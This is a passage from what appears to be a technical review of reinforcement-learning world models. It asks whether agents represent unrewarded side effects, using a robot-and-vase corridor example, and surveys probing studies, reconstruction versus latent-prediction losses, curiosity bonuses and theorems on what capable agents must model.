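Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three kinds of world model on pendulum, cart-pole and two-jointed arm tasks. DreamerV3 learns from reward and reconstructs images, TD-MPC2 learns from reward and predicts its own next latent state, and LeWorldModel learns without reward. They used probes with hidden layers to predict positions and velocities, and expressed the errors as a percentage of the error of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent for positions and between 3 and 22 per cent for velocities, which a single image doesn't show.

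They also had each model predict ten steps ahead and compared its latent states with the encoded real ones. For TD-MPC2 on the cart and pole, the $R^2$ was 29.6% with images alone and 80.8% when the model also received the true velocities, but the reward hardly changed. The agent could thus do its task with a model that predicted badly, which agrees with the errors that He and colleagues found in MuZero's values. Since velocity matters for balancing a pole, an agent that manages with a poor model of it has even less need of a good model of features that don't affect its reward.

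### Features that the task does not need

Three studies come closer to the vase example. Hermann and Lampinen studied image classifiers, not agents, but they could control which features mattered. Each image showed a shape with a texture and a colour, and each network learned to name only one of the three. Hermann and Lampinen then probed every network for all three features, with chance accuracy at 14.3 per cent. The trained feature was easier to decode than in an untrained network. The other two were harder to decode but stayed above chance, and probe accuracy for them fell further in later layers.

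If agents behave like these classifiers, training on reward would weaken the information about the vase in the latent state without removing it. A probe might then find traces of it, most easily in the early layers. The comparison may not hold, though, because a classifier doesn't affect which pictures it sees, and it trains on labels, which give a much steadier signal than rare rewards.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) tested whether robot models encode distractors. The models had learned from human demonstrations, without reward. In six tasks, Hegde, Popov and colleagues added moving shapes or wobbling boxes that had no effect on the robot, then probed the models for them. A control with shuffled targets scored zero or below on every task.

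| Model | Training signal for the latent state | $R^2$ for the task's own state | $R^2$ for the distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecWAM | Redrawing images | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Dreamer | Redrawing images | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| LeWorldModel | Predicting its own next latent state | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | The same, and predicting actions | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Models that didn't reconstruct the image lost the distractors completely. Models that did reconstruct it didn't always keep them, and Dreamer's score for the distractors ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.00 on another. The distractors were shapes and boxes that moved by themselves, so they correspond to the television in the corridor, not the vase.

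In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) probed DreamerV3 for features that the agent does change. Their test world shows one object in front of a random video frame. The agent's four actions change the object's colour, shape and size, while its position jumps at random at every step. There is no reward. DreamerV3's latent state contained the random position almost exactly. It also encoded the shape, but lost this information over 15 steps of imagined future.

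Their own design identifies which parts of the image matter by predicting actions and checking what stays the same from one moment to the next, and it redraws mainly those parts. It kept colour, shape and size almost perfectly through all 15 steps and discarded most of the position. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the vase example. But the design was trained without reward, so the result can't show whether learning from a reward that ignores the object's colour would have removed the colour.

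### Habits that make a relevant variable redundant

An agent can also drop a variable that its reward depends on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. One would expect the agent to need to remember the signal all the way.

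An agent doesn't have to remember the colour once it has settled on a route for each one. If it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can choose the goal from its location. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, and then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that made them slip from one path to the other. The average return fell because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

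The theory behind this is a weaker form of model irrelevance, which requires a representation to give the right rewards and transitions only in states the agent's policy visits and for actions it takes. Suau and colleagues proved that meeting this weaker condition never takes more variables than meeting the full one, and sometimes takes fewer. Hermann and Lampinen found the same effect in classifiers. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than it was before training.

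Policy confounding limits the effect of putting the vase into the reward. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 for breaking it, the Ramp is the better route past an intact vase, and an exact abstraction of the whole problem keeps the vase's condition. But a trained robot turns right every time, so the vase always stays intact and place alone predicts everything the robot experiences. If training goes on long enough, the robot may lose the vase from its latent state even though the reward covers it. Some random exploration would work against this by repeatedly sending the robot into the Hall.

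An agent's habits can also make probe results misleading. In the maze, a probe trained on the agent's own runs to detect the signal would score perfectly by using the location, even if the agent had forgotten the signal. The test has to include states that the agent doesn't normally reach.

### The missing experiment

The table sorts the probed variables by whether the agent could change them and whether its reward depended on them. The vase would be a variable that the agent could change but that its reward did not depend on.

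| Study | Variable | Agent can change it | Reward depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Chess concepts | Yes | Yes |
| de Vries and colleagues | Position and velocity of the car | Yes | Yes |
| Guei and colleagues | Stones, ball, ghosts | Partly | Yes |
| Zhang | Ball, paddle | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang | Score display | Yes | Only as a sign of the bricks left |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | Positions and velocities | Yes | Yes |
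| Singh | Position of the agent | Yes | Yes, through the goal |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Features outside the label | No | No |
| Hegde and colleagues | Moving shapes and boxes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Colour, shape, size | Yes | No reward in training |

No study in the table probed a reward-trained agent for a variable that the agent changes but that doesn't affect its reward. Pendharkar's encoder did lose such a variable, but only on toy images. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether trained agents represent their side effects. The indirect evidence is mixed. Hermann and Lampinen's networks kept a little of the information they didn't need, while two of Hegde and colleagues' models kept none.

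An experiment to fill the gap would not be difficult. Researchers could use a camera version of the corridor, with the television in view, and train the same agent with and without an image-reconstruction loss. They should repeat each version several times at several latent-state sizes, since a large latent state may keep what a small one has to drop. They should also test a large and a small vase, because a reconstruction loss may overlook an object that covers only a few pixels.

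The probes should predict whether the vase is broken from the encoded latent state and again after several imagined steps, to distinguish an agent that doesn't encode the damage from one that encodes it but can't predict it. Their data should come from a scripted robot that visits each place equally often with the vase intact and with it broken. An untrained network, shuffled labels and raw pixels would be the controls. A third group of agents, penalised for breaking the vase, would show how well a probe scores when the vase affects reward. The researcher could then add a penalty computed from the probe, without retraining the model, and see whether the robot takes the Ramp.

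## Reconstruction, prediction and curiosity as pressures to model the unrewarded

An image-reconstruction loss can make the latent state represent a vase even if no reward depends on the vase. Two other common training signals can do the same: prediction of the agent's next latent state, and curiosity, a bonus for encountering things the agent can't yet predict. Each of the three leaves some things out of the latent state, and curiosity can also lead the agent to break the vase.

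### Redrawing the image

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from recorded experience and then train their policy on runs that the model imagines. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, divides a model of this kind into four parts:

- A recurrent network computes a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, latent variable and action.
- An encoder infers the latent variable $z_t$ from the memory and the current image $o_t$.
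- A dynamics network guesses $z_t$ from the memory alone, so the model can run on without images.
- A decoder redraws the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, which together make up the latent state.

The training of DreamerV3 minimises the average of

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\big\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t) \,\big].$$

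The first three terms penalise errors in reconstructing the image and in predicting the reward and whether the run continues ($c_t$). The last, a KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's $z_t$ is from the dynamics network's prediction. It is small when the model could have predicted everything in the image.

In the corridor, rewards and the end of a run don't depend on the vase, so recording it lowers only the image term. With a squared-error decoder, that term is half the sum of the squared errors over all pixels, weighted equally. Suppose the vase starts intact in half of the runs and the robot takes the long route, so that all four images show the vase as it was at the start. Suppose also that an intact and a broken vase differ by 0.5 in each of the three colour values of every pixel the vase covers. A model that doesn't record the vase does best by drawing the average colour, which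 is off by 0.25 per value. Over four images, this adds $4 \times \tfrac12 \times 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.375$ to the loss for each pixel the vase covers. Recording the vase adds at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the KL term, and only once, because the memory predicts it from then on.

With $\beta = 1$, a vase that covers four pixels is worth recording, since it saves 1.5, but a vase that covers one pixel is not. A television that shows a new picture in every image incurs the KL penalty each time, but if it covers 400 pixels, recording it saves up to 37.5 per image. The loss therefore favours the television much more strongly than the vase, and a model with limited capacity may have room only for the television.

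*StarWM* describes the same bias: the larger something is in the image, the stronger its training signal from reconstruction, whatever its role in the dynamics. *Segment to Focus* (2026) gives direct evidence that this happens with large backgrounds. It examined a model that infers actions from video and found that the model reproduced a distracting background with pixel-level accuracy, including the camera shake. When the loss covered only a mask around the agent, the background became a blurry texture. Such a mask would also exclude a vase that stood away from the agent. The evidence that small objects are lost is weaker. In the clearest case, Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball in Breakout, but the latent state probably still contained it.

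Dropping reconstruction also has a drawback, since reward alone gives the encoder much less to learn from, as Islam and Huber note. A theoretical analysis, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), recommends reconstruction when the irrelevant parts of the data vary little and prediction in latent space when they vary a lot. The results of *Contrastive World Models* (2026) are consistent with this advice. Its model has no decoder and instead learns latent states that share as much information as possible with local features of future images. In small-scale experiments, it matched Dreamer on plain scenes and did substantially better with distractors or video backgrounds.

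### Adding reconstruction to MuZero

MuZero's loss has no term for observations, so adding one is a fairly clean test of what reconstruction contributes. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave MuZero a decoder that had to produce the observation at each imagined step. They tested it in five environments. The observations were images in the maze game Minipacman and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and lists of numbers describing a simulated body's state in Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

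Adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero left final performance "relatively unchanged", but performance began improving sooner in every environment except Humanoid. The clearest gain was on Acrobot, where a variant that used search only to compute training targets, and not to act, earned some reward with reconstruction and none without it. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the extra loss makes the model more faithful but doesn't change the role of planning.

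The small change in performance is encouraging for the vase, because a designer could apparently give an agent a fuller model with little loss of return. However, the result comes from clean environments, three of which had no background to redraw. Under video backgrounds, reconstruction clearly lowered the return of Freed and colleagues' agent. Hamrick and colleagues also didn't test whether the fuller model contained anything irrelevant to reward.

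### Predicting the latent state

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder and predicts representations of what it hasn't seen. The largest published example comes from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid patches of video and trained a predictor to fill in their representations, by minimising

$$\big\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar E(y)\big) \big\rVert_1.$$

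Here $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the content to predict, $\Delta$ marks the missing places, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The target comes from $\bar E$, a slowly moving average of the encoder, and "sg" means that training treats the target as a constant. Both measures help prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every input to the same output.

The encoder learned from more than a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues then froze it and trained a second predictor, which also takes actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given goal images, a robot arm could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. No stage used a reward, so a JEPA can represent a great deal that no reward depends on. It is designed to leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

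In the corridor, suppose one number in the latent state records the television's picture, which is $+1$ or $-1$ at random on every step. The best prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 per step, and an encoder that drops the number avoids this error. The vase's next condition follows from its present condition, the robot's position and the action, so the encoder adds no error whether it records the vase or drops it.

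Whether the latent state keeps track of the vase therefore depends on the safeguard against collapse. The one in *LeWorldModel* pushes latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. An encoder can achieve this spread only by recording things that vary, such as a vase that is intact in some runs and broken in others. Anything else that varies predictably would also work, and nothing in the safeguard makes the encoder record the vase instead.

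*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls, only one of which the agent could move. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with differences in the position of the ball the agent could not move, and −0.0008 with differences in the position of the ball it could move. The latent states were well spread out, so the encoder had not collapsed, but it had recorded the position of the wrong ball.

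Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found a more severe failure. LeWorldModel, which succeeds in 98 per cent of trials at pushing one large T-shaped block, succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on a new benchmark with several small objects. Probes could not recover the pusher or the objects from its latent state.

Strohm and colleagues trace this to how little of the image responds to actions. Under random actions, 0.37 per cent of the image changed per step, compared with 0.64 per cent for the large block. Over 25 steps the large block moved about 27 pixels and a small object about one, so an encoder that ignores the small objects loses very little accuracy. Doubling the objects' size made no difference, but making more of the image respond to actions raised success from 0.5 to 53 per cent. A vase that changes once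 in a run, and only in one part of the image, is more like the small objects than the block.

Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success on the original benchmark to 35 per cent and made the objects readable by a probe. The probe result is surprising, since inferring the action doesn't require the position of an untouched object, and Strohm and colleagues present it as an empirical finding. When they shuffled the actions during training, success stayed at 0.3 per cent, so the improvement depended on real actions. No version of the model succeeded on the hardest scenes.

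Pendharkar isolated the effect of predictability by varying the probability that a patch in the image keeps its brightness from one step to the next. The reconstructing encoder always recorded the patch, but the self-predicting encoder recorded it only as it became predictable, even though the patch determined the reward. Enlarging the self-predicting encoder's latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised probe accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56, where chance is 0.5. Adding the reward to the training signal raised accuracy to 0.77, even when only 2 per cent of the steps had reward labels.

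A self-predicting encoder would probably also drop the randomly spinning dial of Lehnert and Littman's combination lock, which a reconstructing encoder would keep.

Latent prediction also tends to favour features that change slowly. According to *MotionJEPA* (2026), JEPA models do at least as well as reconstructing ones when the noise changes at every step, but fail when it stays fixed. A broken vase and the wallpaper behind it are both slow features, so they compete for a place in the representation. Zhang and colleagues saw this competition in their StarWM experiments, which used a contrastive loss that makes the representations of consecutive images similar and those of images from different runs dissimilar. The model recorded the position of a stationary object with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when the background changed at random, but only 0.13 when the background was a continuous video, because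 the video also stays coherent within a run and differs between runs.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that next-frame prediction also misses velocity, because its target is the representation of a single image. One image is enough to show the shards of a broken vase, but a vase rocking on its base may look just like one standing still, and that is when a robot could still catch it.

### Bonuses for curiosity

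Reconstruction and self-prediction both learn from whatever experience the agent collects. If the robot always takes the Ramp, neither method has any breakage to learn from. Curiosity changes what the agent experiences. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) distinguishes extrinsic reward, which an expert supplies for a task, from intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own information. It compares a student who does homework for the grade with one who finds it interesting. An agent with both kinds of reward maximises the discounted sum of $r^e_t + \eta\, r^i_t$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic part.

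Three intrinsic rewards are especially common:

- Prediction error pays for what the agent's model gets wrong. If $\phi$ turns observations into features and $\hat\phi$ is the model's prediction of the next ones, then $r^i_t = \lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$.
- Random network distillation (RND) takes a network $f$ with fixed random weights and trains another, $\hat f$, to copy its output on the observations the agent meets. The reward $r^i_t = \lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$ is large for unfamiliar observations.
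- Disagreement trains $K$ models $w_1, \dots, w_K$ to predict the next latent state and pays for the variance of their predictions, averaged over the $D$ numbers in the latent state: $r^i_t = \frac{1}{D} \sum_d \operatorname{Var}_k\big[w_k(z_t, a_t)_d\big]$.

Plan2Explore uses disagreement inside a Dreamer-style world model to guide exploration. As *Learning to See through Action* (2026) summarises it, an ensemble of one-step predictors estimates the disagreement, and the exploration policy trains within the learned model. The policy can therefore steer towards places where the predictors are likely to disagree before the agent has been there. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same idea to pretrain a world model for driving without any task reward.

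### The noisy television

The best-known weakness of curiosity is that it can reward an agent for observing randomness it cannot learn to predict. Suppose the robot earns a bonus for prediction error, and a television in the corridor shows random pictures. Even a perfect model of a number that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has an average squared error of 1, so the bonus never fades and the robot may stay in front of the screen. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the underlying mistake as confusing uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. A bonus that mixes the two can also pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

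RND avoids part of the noisy-TV problem because its target is a fixed function of the observation, so the bonus for a picture shrinks each time it repeats. Pictures that never repeat can still keep the bonus high. With disagreement, the models all learn the same average, so the variance between their predictions shrinks even though each still predicts the next picture wrongly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding learning progress, the improvement in predictions, which is zero for a screen that no model can learn to predict.

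*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Pathak and co-authors, instead trained the features $\phi$ with an inverse model, which infers the agent's action from $\phi(o_t)$ and $\phi(o_{t+1})$. The curiosity bonus is the prediction error in those features only. The television's picture doesn't help infer the robot's action, so $\phi$ can leave it out, and the robot then gets no bonus for watching it.

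That protection ends when the agent holds the remote control. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a small formal model of a similar case. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or play, which keeps the display on. When the agent presses buttons, the display shows digits and colours according to a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way, so playing teaches it nothing that inspecting would not.

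Viteri and colleagues proved that three kinds of intrinsic reward still make the agent skip the inspection: a bonus for rarely seen observations (over 64 steps or more), a bonus for surprise, and empowerment. They also proved that if the number of possible worlds is finite, a strictly better exploration policy always has a higher undiscounted total of information gained.

### Learning about the vase

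A curious robot would treat a vase differently from a television. Suppose it knows the corridor well but has never entered the Hall. Of its five models, three predict that entering will break the vase and two predict that the vase will stay intact. With 1 for broken and 0 for intact, the variance of their predictions is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The robot breaks the vase on its first visit, after which all five models predict this outcome and the bonus for disagreement disappears.

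If $\eta$ is set so that this variance counts in full, left at Start is worth $0.9 + 0.24 = 1.14$ on that first visit, while right is worth 0.81. A penalty of just over 0.09 protected the vase from the ordinary robot, but the penalty must exceed 0.33 to protect it from the curious one. The bonus matters little in a simulator, or in a laboratory where somebody puts out a new vase before each run, because it disappears once the models' predictions agree. In a house with only one vase, the robot can break it on the first visit, before the bonus disappears.

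*Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) suggests that handling objects teaches an agent about them. In a simulated room with no external rewards, its curious agent came to focus on interacting with objects, and it predicted these interactions much better than the baselines did. Its learned features were also better for detecting and locating objects.

With Pathak's features, the robot may not learn this. An inverse model can predict the robot's actions in the corridor without representing the vase, and if $\phi$ omits the vase, the robot gets no bonus for seeing the shards and learns nothing about them. Strohm and colleagues' result gives some hope that real networks keep more information than they strictly need.

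Breakages can also enter the data without curiosity. A V-JEPA-style model learns from video of other people's accidents, and a designer can add such recordings to a robot's experience. None of these studies tested whether a model trained this way would transfer what it learned to the vase in this Hall.

### How well exploration prepares a model for new rewards

A penalty for breaking the vase, added after training, is a new reward, so the usefulness of exploration depends on how well a model built without a task serves a later task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, testing 24 intrinsic rewards on a common Dreamer agent, with image reconstruction and in two versions without a decoder. Gradients from the intrinsic rewards trained only the exploration policy, so each reward could affect the world model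 only through the experience it collected.

On 25 simulated robot tasks, with the robot's joint state as input, many of these agents matched a reference agent that had trained on the task itself. They learned the new policy entirely inside the finished model, from the rewards in the exploration data, without any interaction directed at the task. A walking robot's exploration in the "stand" environment could also be used for walking and running. With joint-state input, such transfer was about as good as transfer from a task-trained agent.

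Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, was harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the best agent reached only 51 per cent of the reference score. After 500,000 further steps of practice on the task, the best agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. An agent without the pretrained model needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Pretraining reduced only the number of rewarded steps, since it required 5 million steps of exploration first.

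The best bonus in Craftax, Never Give Up, multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, which it estimates with RND. Curiosity combined with image reconstruction performed best across the experiments. Prediction error in the model's latent state gave a mean gain of 17.7 per cent over nine settings, against 12.8 per cent for Pathak's inverse-dynamics features. This is plausible in environments without a "noisy TV", a source of unpredictable observations that the agent cannot control.

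In the Craftax experiments, 50,000 policy updates inside the frozen model gave a better starting score than 5,000, but the agent then learned less from real practice. With 500,000 updates, the starting score stopped improving and later learning got much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate about familiar states but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress. Similarly, a robot that had explored every place but seen only one broken vase would be poor at predicting breakage, which is what the penalty applies to.

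These tests provide little evidence about things that no reward ever depends on, since Craftax rewards the agent for dealing with the game's main objects. They do show that a model can learn useful things about features before any reward depends on them, which MuZero's loss gives no reason to expect.

### Knowing about the vase and protecting it

Keller and colleagues' agent has one world model and two policies, each with its own value network. One policy trains on the curiosity bonus and the other on predicted task reward. Even if the shared model predicted the shards perfectly, the delivery policy would still turn left in the corridor. If the designer replaced the delivery reward with one that subtracts 0.1 for a broken vase, a new policy trained in the same model would take the Ramp. If the designer rewarded shards instead, a policy trained in that model would go into the Hall.

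Reconstruction, self-prediction and curiosity can all supply the knowledge needed to penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but none of them supplies the penalty. Curiosity does motivate the robot, but only to see what happens to the vase. A designer who wants to keep the vase would therefore have to put the penalty in place before exploration begins. Even then, a robot that has to discover the penalty by trial and error will break at least one vase.

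## Theorems on what a capable agent must know about its environment

Reconstruction, self-prediction and curiosity give an agent knowledge that its task may not require. A series of theorems concerns how much an agent must know to perform well. If good performance required an accurate model of the surroundings, a capable robot would have to know what happens to the vase, whatever signal it was trained on.

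### Must a good regulator be a model?

An influential early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system in state $S$ and a regulator that responds with an action $R$. The state and action together produce an outcome $Z$. At an airport, $S$ could be the positions of the aircraft and $R$ the instructions from the control tower. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$.

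Their proof first shows that, in each state, all the actions of an optimal regulator lead to the same outcome. If some led to $z_1$ and others to $z_2$, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. The second step keeps one action in each state and drops the others, which leaves a function from states to actions.

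The theorem's "model" is only that function. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but called them unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the definition "rather silly". A robot that turns left in every state satisfies it, because "always left" is a function from states to actions, and the robot's travel time from Start never varies. Entropy also measures the consistency of outcomes, not their quality, so a robot that breaks the vase on every run regulates as well as one that never breaks it.

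Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replaced this definition with one based on beliefs. Their agent has an internal state $x$, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading, and the environment has a state $y$. An observer chooses a "good set" of pairs $(x,y)$ that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set $R$ of pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret the agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states

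$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently, like those of a person who rules out possibilities after each action and reading and sometimes forgets a detail. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has a single internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes.

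The corridor example shows that such a belief can be of little use to a designer. Suppose a robot has no sensors and always turns left, and the good set contains everything except the long route. Once the robot is in the set "Start with the vase intact, Hall with it broken, Goal with it broken", it never leaves. An observer can therefore attribute to the robot a belief that mentions the vase. This belief is the same at every step, so nobody could use it to tell when the vase breaks.

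Wentworth asked when a regulator must build a model. In his version, the regulator receives data about the system and stores a summary, then learns which of several "games" it has to play and uses the summary to act. He proved that the summary must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the data, under two main conditions. The games must be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities require different play in at least one game, and the summary must hold as little information as possible. The first condition makes the regulator keep all the information that matters in some game, and the second makes it discard the rest, including the vase if no possible game depends on it.

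### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea of varied games precise. The environment is an MDP without a reward or discount factor, and the agent's policy takes a goal as an extra input. The simplest goals require the agent to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and may also specify the action it takes there. A sequential goal lists several such sub-goals in order. The agent achieves an either-or goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

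Richens and colleagues call an agent bounded if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent's policy $\pi$ achieves the goal, and the maximum is the highest probability any policy can reach. The failure rate $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of that maximum. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

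They proved that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s,a)$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an action has a one in ten chance of breaking something, and an agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1. The error in the estimated probability is at most $\sqrt{0.18/90} \approx 0.045$, so the estimate lies between 0.055 and 0.145. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same precision at depth 901. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned the probabilities accurately if it handles deep enough goals.

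In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Both require it to visit state $s$ and take action $a$ a fixed number of times, for example ten, returning to $s$ in between. The first goal is met if the action leads to $s'$ at most $r$ times, and the second if it leads there more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. If the probability $P$ of reaching $s'$ is 0.3, the chance of more than two successes is 0.62, so at $r=2$ an optimal agent commits to the second goal. The chance of at most three successes is 0.65, so at $r=3$ it commits to the first. An observer can therefore estimate that $P$ is about 0.3 by raising $r$ from 0 to 10 and noting where the agent switches. An agent with a positive failure rate $\delta$ may switch too early or too late, and with $\delta = 0.5$ the switch could come anywhere from $r=2$ to $r=4$.

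This argument requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, no procedure can put any bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. It chooses the same action whether two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01.

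They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the definition of a bounded agent. The extracted model's average error still shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The original theorem assumes that the agent acts deterministically and sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose actions randomly, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible goals does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything.

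The extension to hidden states covers even agents that can't see anything, which looks paradoxical. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and will eventually visit the required state often enough, so only the first choice requires knowledge. The agent may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A robot whose camera never shows the vase would therefore need to know how easily the vase breaks only if its goals covered things outside the camera's view.

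Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, such as "the action leads to $s'$ several times in a row, or fails to several times in a row". Suppose an optimal agent chooses to aim for one success over four failures in a row, but for three failures in a row over one success. Then $(1-P)^4 \le P \le (1-P)^3$, so $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of goals. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then covers only the average error over all transitions. A problem of the corridor's size has 200 transition probabilities (ten states, two actions and ten possible next states). A model that wrongly predicts an intact vase after the robot enters the Hall from Start gets two of them wrong by 1, for an average error of 0.01. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be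 completely wrong about the breakage.

Nayebi also proved that to do well on bets about what it can't see, an agent must remember whatever decides them. Suppose the robot is at Goal and can't see the Hall. It may have come through the Hall, breaking the vase, or over the Ramp, leaving it intact. If it has forgotten its route, it must bet the same way in both cases on whether there are shards in the Hall, and it will lose in one of them. But a robot that never faces a bet about shards loses nothing by forgetting its route. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. One corollary is that if two agents do well on the same tests and keep only the distinctions that the tests require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. Two delivery robots of this kind would therefore both leave the vase out of memory.

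*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face, so whatever they know about the world has to be in their memory.

### Models of part of the world

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no real agent performs well on every goal. They proved that if an agent is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse on some goal than that rate allows. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best possible on some sub-goal falls to half the best possible success rate after repeating it 69 times.

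Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. With the earlier example's figures ($P = 0.1$, $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$), their error bound is 0.017 instead of 0.045. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. A designer could use it to confirm that a robot knows how easily the vase breaks, but would first have to find out the true probability independently.

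*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to actions that the agent has a use for. An intent is the result that an action should bring about, such as a block ending up in the robot's gripper. An affordance is a state-action pair for which the intended result happens. The paper proves that an agent that does well on long tasks built from its affordances must encode a model of what those actions lead to. For example, suppose the agent handles tasks of depth 100 and, on any task, has at most a 1 per cent chance of falling more than 0.1 short of the best success rate. The model's error for a given probability is then below 0.11 with more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

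This model leaves out some actions rather than some variables. The corridor robot turns left at Start on every delivery, so the theorem would cover that action and everything it changes, including the vase, if the tasks distinguish all ten states. The theorem would not cover accidents caused by actions the robot never intends, such as backing into a shelf.

Leaving out some actions can also improve planning. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of actions in a task with three blocks. The planner found a rewarding state after an average of 2.75 simulations when it considered only afforded actions, but found none in four simulations when it considered all actions. These are averages over only four runs.

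### What the corridor robot would have to know

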